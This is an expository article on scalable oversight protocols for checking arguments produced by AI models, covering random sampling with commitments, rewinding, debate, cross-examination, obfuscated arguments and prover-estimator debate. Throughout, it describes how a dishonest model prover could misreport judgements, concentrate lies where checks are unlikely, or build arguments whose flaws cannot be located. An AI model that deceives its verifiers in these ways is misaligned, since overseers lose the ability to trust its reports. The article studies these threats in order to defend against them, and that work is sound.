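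The other limitation is that human judgements, unlike random answers, follow patterns. A lawyer who applies a precedent to one lease will probably apply it to a similar one. Chiesa and Liu suggest that if a verifier could learn to predict an oracle from a few questions, it could simulate the later answers itself and use an ordinary PCP. Human judgements are presumably more predictable than random answers but less predictable than such an oracle.

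Chiesa and Liu's impossibility results also hold for a judge who nearly always follows a simple rule, as long as every finite pattern of exceptions has a nonzero probability. Their definition requires a verifier to work with probability 1 over the choice of oracle, and each of the verifier's runs depends on a finite number of answers. A verifier therefore fails the definition if it is defeated by any finite pattern of answers that has a nonzero probability. Barbara and colleagues instead measure errors on average over the oracle, so their theorem might not apply to a predictable judge. But a guarantee that holds on average over judges would be weaker, because a dishonest prover chooses which questions the argument raises and will favour those where the judge departs from her rule.

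Structure in the oracle doesn't guarantee that sampling will work either. Chiesa and Liu prove that PCPs can't reduce the reading to o(t) symbols when the oracle is a random low-degree polynomial. Such an oracle is like a lawyer who does have opinions about precedent 3 and contract 5. Yet Chen, Chiesa and Spooner constructed short arguments for computations with the same kind of oracle, sound against provers of limited power. *Proof-Carrying Data From Arithmetized Random Oracles*, which proposes a different oracle, notes that the low-degree polynomial model appears difficult to realise in practice. Chiesa and Liu call a simple test for which oracles rule out useful PCPs the holy grail of the subject, but they don't have one. So although human judgement has patterns, we don't yet know whether any of them would help.

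A designer could avoid the oracle by training a model to predict the lawyer's judgements and using it to judge every step. The model is a program, so a prover can translate its calculations into equations and encode them. Cryptographers do something similar with hash functions, which scramble data in a way that resembles a random oracle. Chiesa and Liu explain that a proof about n uses of a hash function typically has to account for every operation in all n uses, so researchers design special hash functions that reduce this work. If one prediction by the model took a trillion operations, a proof about 1,000 predictions would have to cover a quadrillion operations.

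Such a proof would show that the model accepts all 1,000 steps, but not that the lawyer would. The verifier could ask her about a random sample of them. If she and the model often disagreed, a small sample would probably reveal it, but it could easily miss a single disagreement.

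## When is a random sample of judgements enough?

A random sample of judgements is enough when a false conclusion would require many false judgements, the prover fixes all its answers before the verifier draws the sample, and the verifier knows how the answers combine into a conclusion. Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) built protocols around these conditions and proved the protocols sound.

Suppose a council has received 1,000 letters about a plan to close a road, of which 400 support the plan and 600 oppose it. A model produces a list classifying each letter, and the list shows at least half supporting the plan. Some letters are sarcastic or ambiguous, so a person has to read a letter to check its classification. For the list to show that much support, at least 100 letters, or one in ten, must be misclassified. If the council's clerk checks 29 letters at random, there is about a 95% chance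 of finding a misclassified one, and the clerk can leave the other 971 unread.

A small random sample is not enough to verify a deduction with 1,000 indispensable steps. The model can defend a false conclusion by misreporting just one bad step as good, and you would have to check 950 randomly chosen steps to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Many arguments fall between these two. For example, a conclusion might require ten conditions, each of which holds if at least half of its own 100 judgements are favourable. If one condition fails by 60 to 40, the model can hide this by misreporting ten of the 1,000 judgements, and the verifier needs 258 checks.

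### Robustness

In an ε-robust computation whose questions don't depend on one another, ε is the fraction of answers that can change without affecting the conclusion. For the letters, ε can be as high as 9.9%, because changing 99 answers can't raise the number of supporters from 400 to 500.

Chen and colleagues require robustness for every possible input. A simple majority vote would not meet this requirement, since a different set of 1,000 letters might split 500 to 500. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, requires robustness only for the input at hand. This weaker requirement is reasonable for letters that the public wrote, but it doesn't help with a deduction that the prover writes. A deduction with 100 bad steps is robustly invalid, so a dishonest prover would write one with a single bad step instead.

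The definition is more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers. A contract review might first ask which country's law applies, and then ask 999 questions about that law. If the first answer changes from England to France, all the later questions change too. Comparing the two reviews entry by entry could show 1,000 differences, although only one answer is false.

Chen and colleagues therefore count only the changes that somebody makes directly. That person first changes some of the true answers to the first-level questions. The resulting answers determine the second-level questions, and the person then changes some of the judge's true answers to those. This continues to the last level. The computation is ε-robust if the conclusion stays the same whenever these direct changes add up to at most a fraction ε of the judgements.

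Guan and colleagues give a shorter version. The computation can be run on any list of answers. If at most a fraction ε of them differ from the answers the judge would give to the questions actually asked, the conclusion must be the true one.

One false answer can ruin the contract review by either count. The prover falsely says that French law applies, then truthfully answers 999 questions about French law. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, expects most computations in practice to have at least one such weak point, though it is discussing stability, a related condition in some debate protocols. If the verifier can identify the weak points, it can put those few questions to the judge every time and sample the rest.

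### The simplest protocol

The clerk could ask the model for all 1,000 answers, have a computer count them, and then judge 29 letters at random. That already works, provided the model sends the whole list before she draws her sample. But a list of a billion answers may be too long to receive, or the rule for combining them too slow to run. Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol handles such cases in five steps:

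1. The prover works through the whole computation and writes down every question and answer.
2. It sends a short commitment to this list.
3. It gives a short proof that the committed list contains the questions the rule requires, and that the answers lead to the claimed conclusion.
4. The verifier draws 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them with evidence that they belong to the committed list.
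5. The verifier puts each revealed question to the judge and accepts if all the answers match.

The commitment uses a hash tree. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and nobody knows how to find two texts that give the same string under a good hash function. The prover hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string, the root, remains. To reveal one entry out of 1,024, the prover sends the entry and ten other strings from the tree, one for each level. The verifier uses them to recompute the root, and a changed entry would give a different root.

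The short proof in step 3 comes from a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, in which the prover commits to a PCP and the verifier reads a few of its symbols. The impossibility theorems about oracles don't rule this out, because nobody consults the judge in step 3. Her claimed answers are fixed entries in a list, and the rule that combines them is an ordinary formula. Kilian's protocol also shows that the prover knows a suitable list. Showing only that one exists wouldn't be enough, because a root is much shorter than a list, so many lists share each root even though nobody can find them.

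The commitment, the short proof and the sample each prevent a different lie. Without the commitment, the model could wait to see which letters the clerk draws, answer those honestly and misreport others. Without the short proof, it could commit to an honest list, with 600 letters against the plan, and still announce that most letters support it, because every revealed entry would pass. Without the sample, it could commit to an invented list that adds up correctly.

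If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, the probability that 2/ε random draws all miss them is at most 1/e², or about 13.5%. Chen and colleagues add the small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography, and give a loose upper bound of 1/2 on the soundness error.

In the theorems, completeness depends on the prover being able to put every question to the same judge as the verifier. In practice, the model would have to predict the clerk's answers. If an honest model predicts 97% of them correctly, all 29 checks will match only 41% of the time. The clerk would have to make more checks and allow a few mismatches, as with a judge who sometimes flags good steps.

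### Provers with unlimited computing power

A hash tree binds a prover only if the prover can't find two texts with the same hash. Guan and colleagues doubt that relying on such assumptions is prudent when supervising AI. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would, if correct, allow a faster attack on the elliptic-curve problem behind much of today's cryptography. Hash functions are a different kind of tool, but an overseer might reasonably prefer a guarantee that doesn't depend on what a model can't compute.

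Chen and colleagues also have protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. When the questions are independent, the prover doesn't have to commit to its answers. Only one list of answers is true, and the prover can't alter the entries the verifier reads, because the verifier asks the judge about each one. The verifier therefore needs an interactive proof of proximity, a test that reads a few entries and probably rejects if the list is far from every list that would support the conclusion. If the claim is false, robustness guarantees that the true list is far enough away. A separate interactive proof shows that the prover has revealed the right questions.

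A random sample of judgements is not enough when later questions depend on earlier answers. A proximity test then shows only that the second-level questions follow from some list of answers close to the true first-level list. Many lists are that close, and the prover could switch between them to suit the sample.

To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum for each level, a string calculated from that level's entries. No two lists close to the true one have the same checksum. For three yes-or-no answers a, b and c, the parities of a + b and b + c are a sufficient checksum if at most one answer is wrong. If the true answers are 000, the lists 000, 100, 010 and 001 have the checksums 00, 10, 11 and 01. The list 111 also has the checksum 00, but it differs from the true list in too many places to pass the proximity test.

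More computing power doesn't help the prover here, because no two nearby lists have the same checksum. But the checksum's length grows with the number of false entries it has to tolerate.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues remove both the hash tree and the checksums by using the verifier's control over the machine that runs the model. After the model has computed its list, the verifier saves the model's state, requests one entry, restores the saved state, and requests the next. Every request starts from the same state, so the model's answer can depend only on the position requested and not on the verifier's other requests. This has the same effect as fixing the list in advance.

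The guarantee holds against provers of any computing power, as long as the verifier can rewind the prover's entire memory. It fails if the prover can save information in outside storage.

They also built the protocol and tested it on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that sees six pixels of an image and names the right digit 59.4% of the time. The claim being checked was that most of the judge's verdicts, over many random sets of six pixels, favoured a given digit. The number of verdicts ranged from 256 to 67 million, but for a soundness error of about one in a trillion, the median number that the verifier checked stayed between 74 and 80 because ε stayed near 0.3. With 67 million verdicts, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

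Guan and colleagues chose 50 images on which the vote was clearly one-sided, so their test doesn't show how many realistic tasks are robust. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated such a majority from about as many random verdicts without a prover. Similarly, if the clerk judged 65 random letters herself and went with the majority, she would be right about 95% of the time.

The model's list still saves her work, because finding a false entry is easier than estimating a proportion. The saving is larger when the vote is closer. If a huge pile of letters split 51 to 49 against the plan, she would need to judge about 6,800 letters on her own but only about 300 with a committed list. The protocol is also useful for rules more complicated than a vote, such as those that use earlier answers to choose later questions.

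### One question for a low-degree judge

Chen and colleagues' other main result doesn't require robustness. If the judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, and she can answer at any point of a finite field, the verifier needs to ask her only one question. This holds even for a deduction with 1,000 necessary steps.

Suppose the lawyer's answer for precedent x and contract y is 1 − x − y + 2xy, in the field of remainders after division by 7. A computation uses her answers on whether precedents 0 and 1 apply to contract 1, which are 0 and 1 respectively. The prover writes one polynomial for the questions, G(z) = (z − 1, 1), so that G(1) and G(2) are the two questions, and another, F, for the answers. Substituting G(z) into the lawyer's polynomial gives F(z) = z − 1.

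The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that the conclusion follows from their values at z = 1 and z = 2. The verifier then picks a random z, has the prover reveal G(z) and F(z), and asks the lawyer the question G(z). If the prover had changed the first answer to 1, the straight line through its two answers would be the constant 1. This matches the lawyer's answer, z − 1, only at z = 2, so the verifier would catch the lie for the other six of the seven values of z.

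A dishonest prover might use a polynomial of higher degree that agrees with the true one at more points, so a real protocol needs a large field. If there are 1,000 questions, the judge's polynomial has degree 20, and the field has 2^128 elements, then a false F matches the true one at no more than 20,000 points. The chance that a check at a random z misses the lie is then below one in 10^34.

At z = 5, the verifier has to ask about precedent 4, which doesn't exist. For a database, someone can calculate the missing answers, because any table of yes-or-no records extends to a low-degree polynomial. For a million records, the degree is about 20. But the polynomial's value at a random point depends on all million records, so a trusted host has to calculate it. The records also mustn't change between the prover's commitment and the verifier's question. An archive could meet these conditions, but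 the web, which Chen and colleagues give as an example, has no single host and changes constantly.

The assumption is harder to justify for a learned judge. Chen and colleagues describe this protocol as a first step towards handling judges that a simple class of machine-learning models can learn. But if a polynomial matched the judge on 99% of questions, the protocol would verify the polynomial's answers, and the prover would look for questions in the other 1%. If the polynomial matched her exactly and had few enough coefficients to learn, the verifier could calculate her answers without asking her.

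The table compares the resources required for a fixed soundness error, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the length of the input, ℓ is the total number of judgements, d is the number of levels of dependent questions, and D is the depth of the computation (the length of its longest chain of operations).

| Protocol | Sound against | Questions to the judge | Verifier's computing time | Rounds |
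|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | Any prover | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Robust, dependent questions, checksums | Any prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, hash tree | Provers of limited power | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Robust, rewinding | Any prover that the verifier can fully rewind | 1/ε | 1/ε + n, after reading the rule once | Logarithmic |
| Low-degree judge | Provers of limited power | 1 | n | Logarithmic |

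The first two protocols reduce the number of judgements needed, but not necessarily the amount of computing. With a million judgements, ε = 0.1 and a depth of 20, εℓD is two million, which is more work than adding up the answers. The protocols can still be worthwhile when each judgement takes a person several minutes.

### Can repetition make an argument robust?

Chen and colleagues suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave a formal theory of this as an open problem.

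Taking a majority vote on each step separately can't reduce the number of checks the long deduction needs. Suppose nine people judge each of the 1,000 steps, and a step passes if at least five accept it. If all nine would reject the one bad step, the prover now has to misreport five judgements instead of one. But those five are among 9,000 judgements, and a 95% chance of finding at least one of them takes more than 4,000 checks instead of 950. Larger groups don't help, because the smallest of the 1,000 groups contains at most a thousandth of all the judgements, and the prover can concentrate its lies there.

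AISI asks whether natural-language arguments could have something like the threshold theorems, which show that unstable computations can be made stable, as with error correction in computers. Such theorems typically assume that faults occur at random, but a dishonest prover chooses where to lie.

Asking several people can still make the judgements more accurate, which matters because the protocols treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. Suppose the clerk would misread 60 sarcastic letters as support for the road closure. Her judgements would then split 540 to 460 against it, and the model would need to misreport only 40 letters. Catching this would take about 70 checks instead of 29. If she would misread 100 letters, the model could report every letter as she would judge it and pass every check.

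If nine people are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority answer is right 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time.

Language models used as judges are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. When k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

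k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 independent judges, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation would be worth more than about 2.6. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if they had erred independently. The best single model scored 71.8%.

Rephrasing the prompt doesn't seem to stop model judges from making the same errors. Kohli got similar results with different prompts. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and changing the prompt style, model family or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

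Human judges may be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli's figures for the human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions. But the annotators' majority defined the correct answer, so a bias that most of them shared would have counted as correct. AISI warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

AISI lists the independence of evidence as an open problem. A model can offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source, and an overseer who counts them separately will become overconfident. If 300 of the council's letters are copies of one campaign's template, a clerk who misreads the template will misread all 300. AISI asks how to recognise independence in practice, what kind of independence a proof of soundness needs, and whether overseers could use their oversight methods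 to settle questions about independence.

### The rule that combines the judgements

All of these protocols need a formal description of the computation that specifies which questions to ask and how the answers lead to a conclusion. For the letters, the rule is a simple count. But a literature review rarely states how many weak studies would outweigh a strong one, and a legal opinion may not identify which of its arguments could be removed without changing its conclusion.

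If the prover supplies the missing rule, it can choose one that leads from true judgements to a false conclusion. For example, the rule could count each letter from a business ten times. Every sampled judgement would pass, because the fault is in the rule. Someone therefore has to judge the rule as a whole before sampling can begin.

The verifier also has to know ε. Guan and colleagues could calculate it because they had all the classifier's verdicts, but a verifier who had every judgement wouldn't need to sample. If the clerk assumes that a false claim requires 10% of the answers to be false when it requires only 1%, her 29 checks have about a 25% chance of finding a misreport.

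She can avoid relying on an unknown margin by requiring more support than the claim needs. Suppose she accepts that at least half of the letters support the plan only if the model's list shows at least 600 in favour. If fewer than half of the letters actually do, more than 100 entries must be false. However, she also has to reject true claims with support between 50% and 60%.

This works for a vote because the clerk can state the rule and change its threshold. Chen and colleagues leave open what a verifier could do without a description of the computation, for example when people train a model on a task they don't know how to do themselves.

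## Can an opposing model find the part worth checking?

An opposing model can point a judge to the step worth checking, as long as the model can find the flaw itself. If a 1,000-step argument has a single bad step, one random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. An opposing model that has found the bad step can identify it, and the judge then reads only that step.

The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws. He gave himself enormous power through a few well-placed phrases that legislators didn't notice when they passed the laws. A random sample of clauses would probably have missed those phrases too, but a rival drafter with Moses's skill would have known where to look.

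### Ten rounds of dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other in short statements, with a human deciding which model gave the most true and useful information. One version of the game narrows a long argument to a single step.

Suppose a contract dispute involves 1,024 events, such as late deliveries and waived fees, and a lawyer has to judge how each one changes the balance one company owes another. The prover says the balance started at zero and ended at £90,000. The opponent disagrees, so the prover has to state the balance after event 512, and says £40,000. If that figure is wrong, the opponent disputes the first half; otherwise the error must be in the second half, and the opponent disputes that.

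After ten rounds, one event is left. By then the prover has said, for example, that the balance was £12,000 before this event and £15,000 after it. The lawyer judges whether the event added £3,000, and her answer decides the debate.

If a claim about a series of events is false, at least one half of it is false, whatever balance the prover states for the midpoint. An opponent who knows the true balances can therefore keep picking a false half until a single event is left. If the prover is honest and states the true midpoint balances, the lawyer will accept the final event whichever halves the opponent picks.

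Each round doubles the number of events the debate can cover, so 40 rounds are enough for a trillion. This is why debate, like interactive proofs with a single prover, can check any claim in PSPACE, the class of claims that need only polynomial memory. Debate doesn't need the algebra those proofs use. The lawyer answers one ordinary question about one event, so the method works with any judge.

The impossibility theorems don't apply here because they concern a verifier with no honest opponent to point out the one step on which two judges differ. A dishonest opponent gains nothing by pointing out a good step, because the judge will accept that step.

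### Cross-examination

A prover in a long debate can adjust its answers to suit each dispute. When defending the footbridge memo, it could define "major" as expensive when the opponent mentions a loose £50 bolt, and as dangerous when the opponent asks whether the bridge can carry its load.

*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in late 2019, introduced cross-examination, which prevents this. The opponent puts its question to a fresh copy of the prover that has not seen the debate. The copy can't choose its answer to suit the debate, so the prover needs a fixed set of answers that hold up whatever the opponent asks. Having the prover commit to its answers in advance, or rewinding it to an earlier state before asking the question, has the same effect.

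Cross-examination also lets a debate check proofs that are too long to write down. Suppose the prover claims that a network with 2^100 points, described by a short rule, has a valid three-colouring. The opponent names two linked points that it claims have the same colour. The verifier asks one copy of the prover for the colour of the first point and another copy for the colour of the second. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends the claims that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of claims with proofs that a computer can check in exponential time.

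### Debate with limited computing power

To follow an error through a trillion events, the opponent has to know the true balance after the first half-trillion. No real model could calculate that if every event needed a separate judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest side does only a feasible amount of work. With cross-examination and a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three steps:

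1. The prover writes out the whole argument, including its prediction of the judge's answer at each step.
2. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier reads that step and puts at most one question to the judge.

If the argument has T steps, the honest side needs about T log T work, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. The theorem also covers cases where the prover first proposes a solution, such as a research plan, and then argues for it.

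The verifier also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a verifier must inspect when the debaters have unlimited computing power. For a calculation with s simple operations, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. If s is 1,000, the verifier reads about 13 bits, ten to identify the disputed operation and three for its claimed result and two inputs. They also prove that if a claim depends on n separate bits, the verifier must read at least log₂ n bits. In a prose argument, the verifier would also have to read the disputed step and its premises.

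The 2023 theorem has demanding assumptions. The prover must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time, and both models must predict the judge's answers accurately. The judge's answers count as correct by definition.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues relax this for judges who sometimes answer the same question differently. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out those with clear methodological flaws. The prover estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would find such a flaw in one study. If the opponent disputes this, several raters judge the study, and the prover wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

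Small errors in such estimates can add up, so the theorem requires a limit K on their effect. If the judge's probabilities change by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by at most Kδ. The number of judgements needed grows as K². If the judge must accept all 1,000 steps of a chain, K can be close to 1,000, so K² is about a million, far more than the number of steps. The method saves judgements only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 here.

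The constants are also large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A practical version would presumably allow a wider margin of error and use far fewer judgements.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Many useful arguments are too long to write out in full. A model might solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person, so the full argument would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, the prover writes only the first 1,000 steps, the opponent disputes one, and the prover then writes the 1,000 steps that justify it.

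An opposing model helps only if it can identify which step to dispute. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

The standard example uses a 600-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but a dishonest prover claims that it is. The prover divides the range from 2 to the number's square root into 1,000 intervals and states, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. The prover and the opposing model can both establish this by running the test. But to find the false statement they would have to locate a factor, and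 nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers of this size.

If the opponent guesses, it picks the right interval one time in 1,000, no better than a random check. The prover then divides that interval into another 1,000, and the opponent has to guess again. Reaching single numbers would take about 100 rounds, and the chance of guessing right every time is one in 10^300.

A judge could settle this case by running the Miller–Rabin test, but most claims have no such test. Doubly-efficient debate blocks the trick by requiring the prover to write out all 10^300 divisions, which it can't do. This requirement also rules out honest arguments when the model knows the answer but can't write out its argument in a form that people could check.

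*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses a possible remedy. The opponent multiplies two primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of the prover, which has to identify the intervals that contain a factor. The opponent chose the primes, so it can check the answer. The copy can't answer, which suggests that the prover couldn't have determined that its original statements were true either.

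The opponent cannot always make such questions with a hidden answer. Suppose the problem is to find an input that hashes to a given string. The opponent can choose an input, hash it, and ask about the result. But if the target string is fixed in advance, the opponent would have to solve the problem before asking the question. A reader of the essay also objected that the copy could reply, "I don't know". An author conceded that they had no good way to formalise when two problems are similar enough for that reply to count against the prover.

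### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It acts as an estimator that states how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the prover has to find a mistake in those probabilities:

1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
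2. The prover divides the claim into a few subclaims, with an agreed rule for how their answers settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim to divide further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The estimator gives probabilities for the new subclaims. The prover gains if these imply that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction it said, and loses if they imply the opposite.
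6. They repeat this until the last subclaim is small enough for the judge to settle. The prover then gains or loses by the size of the estimator's error.

Suppose the prover divides the false claim about the 600-digit number into ten intervals. The estimator treats each interval as equally likely to be the one that contains a factor, so it gives each a 90% chance of containing none. If the prover picks an interval and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator wins without locating the factor, because the prover hasn't located it either.

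But a dishonest estimator could give the same probabilities for a number that really is prime. The honest prover knows that none of the ten intervals contains a factor, but each estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. Together these errors make the conclusion badly wrong, yet the prover can challenge only one of them.

To prevent this, the theorem requires the honest prover to find a *stable* way of dividing the claim. Suppose someone randomly changes the true answers to the subclaims, each with probability at most ε. The division is ρ-stable if every such way of changing the answers changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of a field's papers support a claim and a majority decides, ρ is 4. If the claim needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10.

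Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest prover who catches the estimator late can still recover its earlier losses. With d rounds of division, they prove two guarantees:

- If the honest prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable division, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error. The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, even if the prover's divisions are unstable.

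A prover that lies on a tenth of the questions loses about a tenth of its reward, so training should push it towards correct answers. If no stable division exists, the protocol can reject a true claim, but the prover still gains nothing extra by making a false one.

The second guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a judge can't watch one debate and conclude that the claim is true. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its method for constructing one can't be run in practice because it uses the correct answers to the subclaims, so a developer would have to hope that training finds an estimator as good.

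The compute the estimator needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, q. It includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten.

The first version, from 2025, had an error in the main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected version uses the separate probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now coauthors.

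### A simpler protocol, and a limit

Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Brown-Cohen on another protocol. As before, the prover divides the claim into subclaims, but now it also labels each one true or false. If changing a few labels could too easily change the conclusion, the opponent points this out and the prover loses. Otherwise the opponent picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one until a single small claim is left for the judge to settle.

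The opponent calculates how much each subclaim matters to the conclusion and picks the important ones more often, so it doesn't need to know which one is false. For example, suppose a claim requires one key premise to be true and also a majority of 99 papers to support it, and the prover says 66 do. The opponent should check the key premise about a fifth of the time, and a random one of those 66 papers the rest of the time. If the claim is false, this finds an error at least a fifth of the time. Picking evenly among all 100 items would find a false key premise only one time in 100.

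Li and colleagues prove that each debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. This bound holds for every individual claim, not only on average, and neither side can do better than by following the protocol honestly. They also show that ρ-stability is the same as a limit on *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity researchers already used to study how many queries a verifier needs. The robustness in Chen, Kalai and Xi's sampling protocols implies such a limit.

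How much checking this saves depends on the argument. Suppose a claim depends on a majority of 99 topics, each topic depends on a majority of 99 papers, and the prover says that two thirds are in support at each level. Here ρ is about 4 and there are two rounds, so each debate has at least about a 1 in 4², or 1 in 16, chance of catching a false claim. About 47 debates, with one judgement each, give a 95% chance of catching it, without judging all 9,801 papers.

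If a chain of about 1,000 necessary steps is arranged as a binary tree, ρ is 2 and the debate has ten rounds. Each debate then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a single bad step, which is no better than picking a step at random.

Li and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the opponent and judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Together, they need a number of questions proportional to ρ^d. This limit includes the opponent's predictions of the judge, so it is consistent with the result that doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgement for such a chain. In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent predicts the judge's answer at all 1,000 steps before it names one step.

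### Random or directed checking

The table compares three ways to check a chain of 1,000 necessary steps. The last row assumes a judge who wrongly rejects 5% of good steps.

| | Random sampling | An opponent names a step | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements for a 95% chance of catching one bad step | 950 | 1, if the opponent can find it | About 3,000 |
| What the second model must do | Nothing | Find the bad step | Calculate how much each subclaim matters |
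| Chance that a sound argument fails one check | 5% | Close to 100% if the opponent is dishonest | Close to 100% if a dishonest opponent ignores the required odds |

Directed checking takes far less work to find a single flaw, but the verifier has to trust the opponent's ability and effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that humans judge disputes during training, and that users of the finished system trust an answer if the opponent raises no objection. But an opponent may stay silent either because the argument is sound or because it missed a flaw. Two copies of one model will probably miss many of the same flaws.

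The verifier can partly measure how well the opponent finds errors by planting some in sound arguments and counting how many the opponent catches, but a dishonest prover may write flaws that are harder to find than the planted ones. The verifier can also check a random sample of the steps that the opponent left alone, though a single flaw could easily fall outside the sample.

Directed checking is also more vulnerable than random checking to a judge's systematic errors. If she wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, a sound 1,000-step argument contains about 50 steps that she would reject. A random check has a 5% chance of landing on one of them, but a dishonest opponent who can predict her answers needs to find only one to win, and so can beat an honest prover in almost every debate. A dishonest prover can exploit the opposite error by choosing a flaw that she would accept, which neither random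 nor directed checking will expose.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges who answer some questions wrongly as an open problem. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the verifier could reduce the problem by drawing the subclaims itself with the same probabilities, so that the opponent couldn't pick ones the judge gets wrong. If her errors were spread evenly, a sound argument would then lose about 5% of debates. The verifier would have to compare a claim's loss rate with that 5%, which takes many more debates than rejecting the claim after one loss.

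## Can a model rewrite its argument so that each part can be checked alone?

A model can rewrite many arguments as short modules that a judge can check without reading the rest. Each check then takes less work, but the verifier still can't rely on a small sample. One bad step in the original usually becomes one bad module, and random checks are no more likely to find it.

Formats for splitting an argument into separately checkable parts range from near-prose to formal proof. In those closest to prose, a judge still has to assess every part. In the most formal ones, a program checks all the steps, and the judge only has to decide whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original prose.

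### A proof in four modules

Someone claims that if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n, where n is a whole number, and offers this proof:

> If 12 divides n², then so do 3 and 4. A prime number that divides n² also divides n, so 3 divides n. In the same way, 4 divides n. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor, their product 12 divides n.

The claim is false for n = 6, since 12 divides 36 but not 6. A hurried reader could still accept the proof, because the words "in the same way" cover the bad step. Here is the same proof as four modules:

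| Module | Premises | Conclusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p is prime and divides n² | p divides n | A prime that divides a product divides one of its factors |
| 2 | 12 divides n² | 3 divides n | 3 divides 12, so it divides n². Apply module 1 with p = 3 |
| 3 | 12 divides n² | 4 divides n | 4 divides 12, so it divides n². Apply module 1 with p = 4 |
| 4 | 12 divides n² | 12 divides n | By modules 2 and 3, both 3 and 4 divide n, and they have no common factor |

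To check module 3, a judge needs only that row and the premises and conclusion of module 1. Module 1 requires p to be prime, and 4 isn't prime, so module 3 fails. The other three modules are correct.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, call this format Pseudo-Formalization. Each module states its premises, conclusion and proof in natural language. A module can inherit premises from a parent, so a premise such as "n is a whole number" needs to appear only once. It can also cite other modules, as long as the citations don't form a circle. Without that rule, one module could prove that a footbridge is safe because the council keeps it open, another could prove that the council keeps it open because it is safe, and both would pass when checked alone.

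The format would help expose the footbridge memo's use of "major" in two senses. The £10,000 definition would have to appear in the module that concludes that the bridge can carry its load, and an engineer could then see that the conclusion doesn't follow. The format wouldn't expose the wrong rated load, because a judge checking a module takes its premises as given.

If each module is at most L characters long, inherits from at most D others and cites at most q, a judge needs to read at most (1 + D + q)L characters to check one module. When L is 2,000, D is 3 and q is 5, that is 18,000 characters, however many modules the proof has. Barkallah and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a procedure that checks every module. The bound limits how much a judge has to read at once, but it does not limit how often a faulty proof passes.

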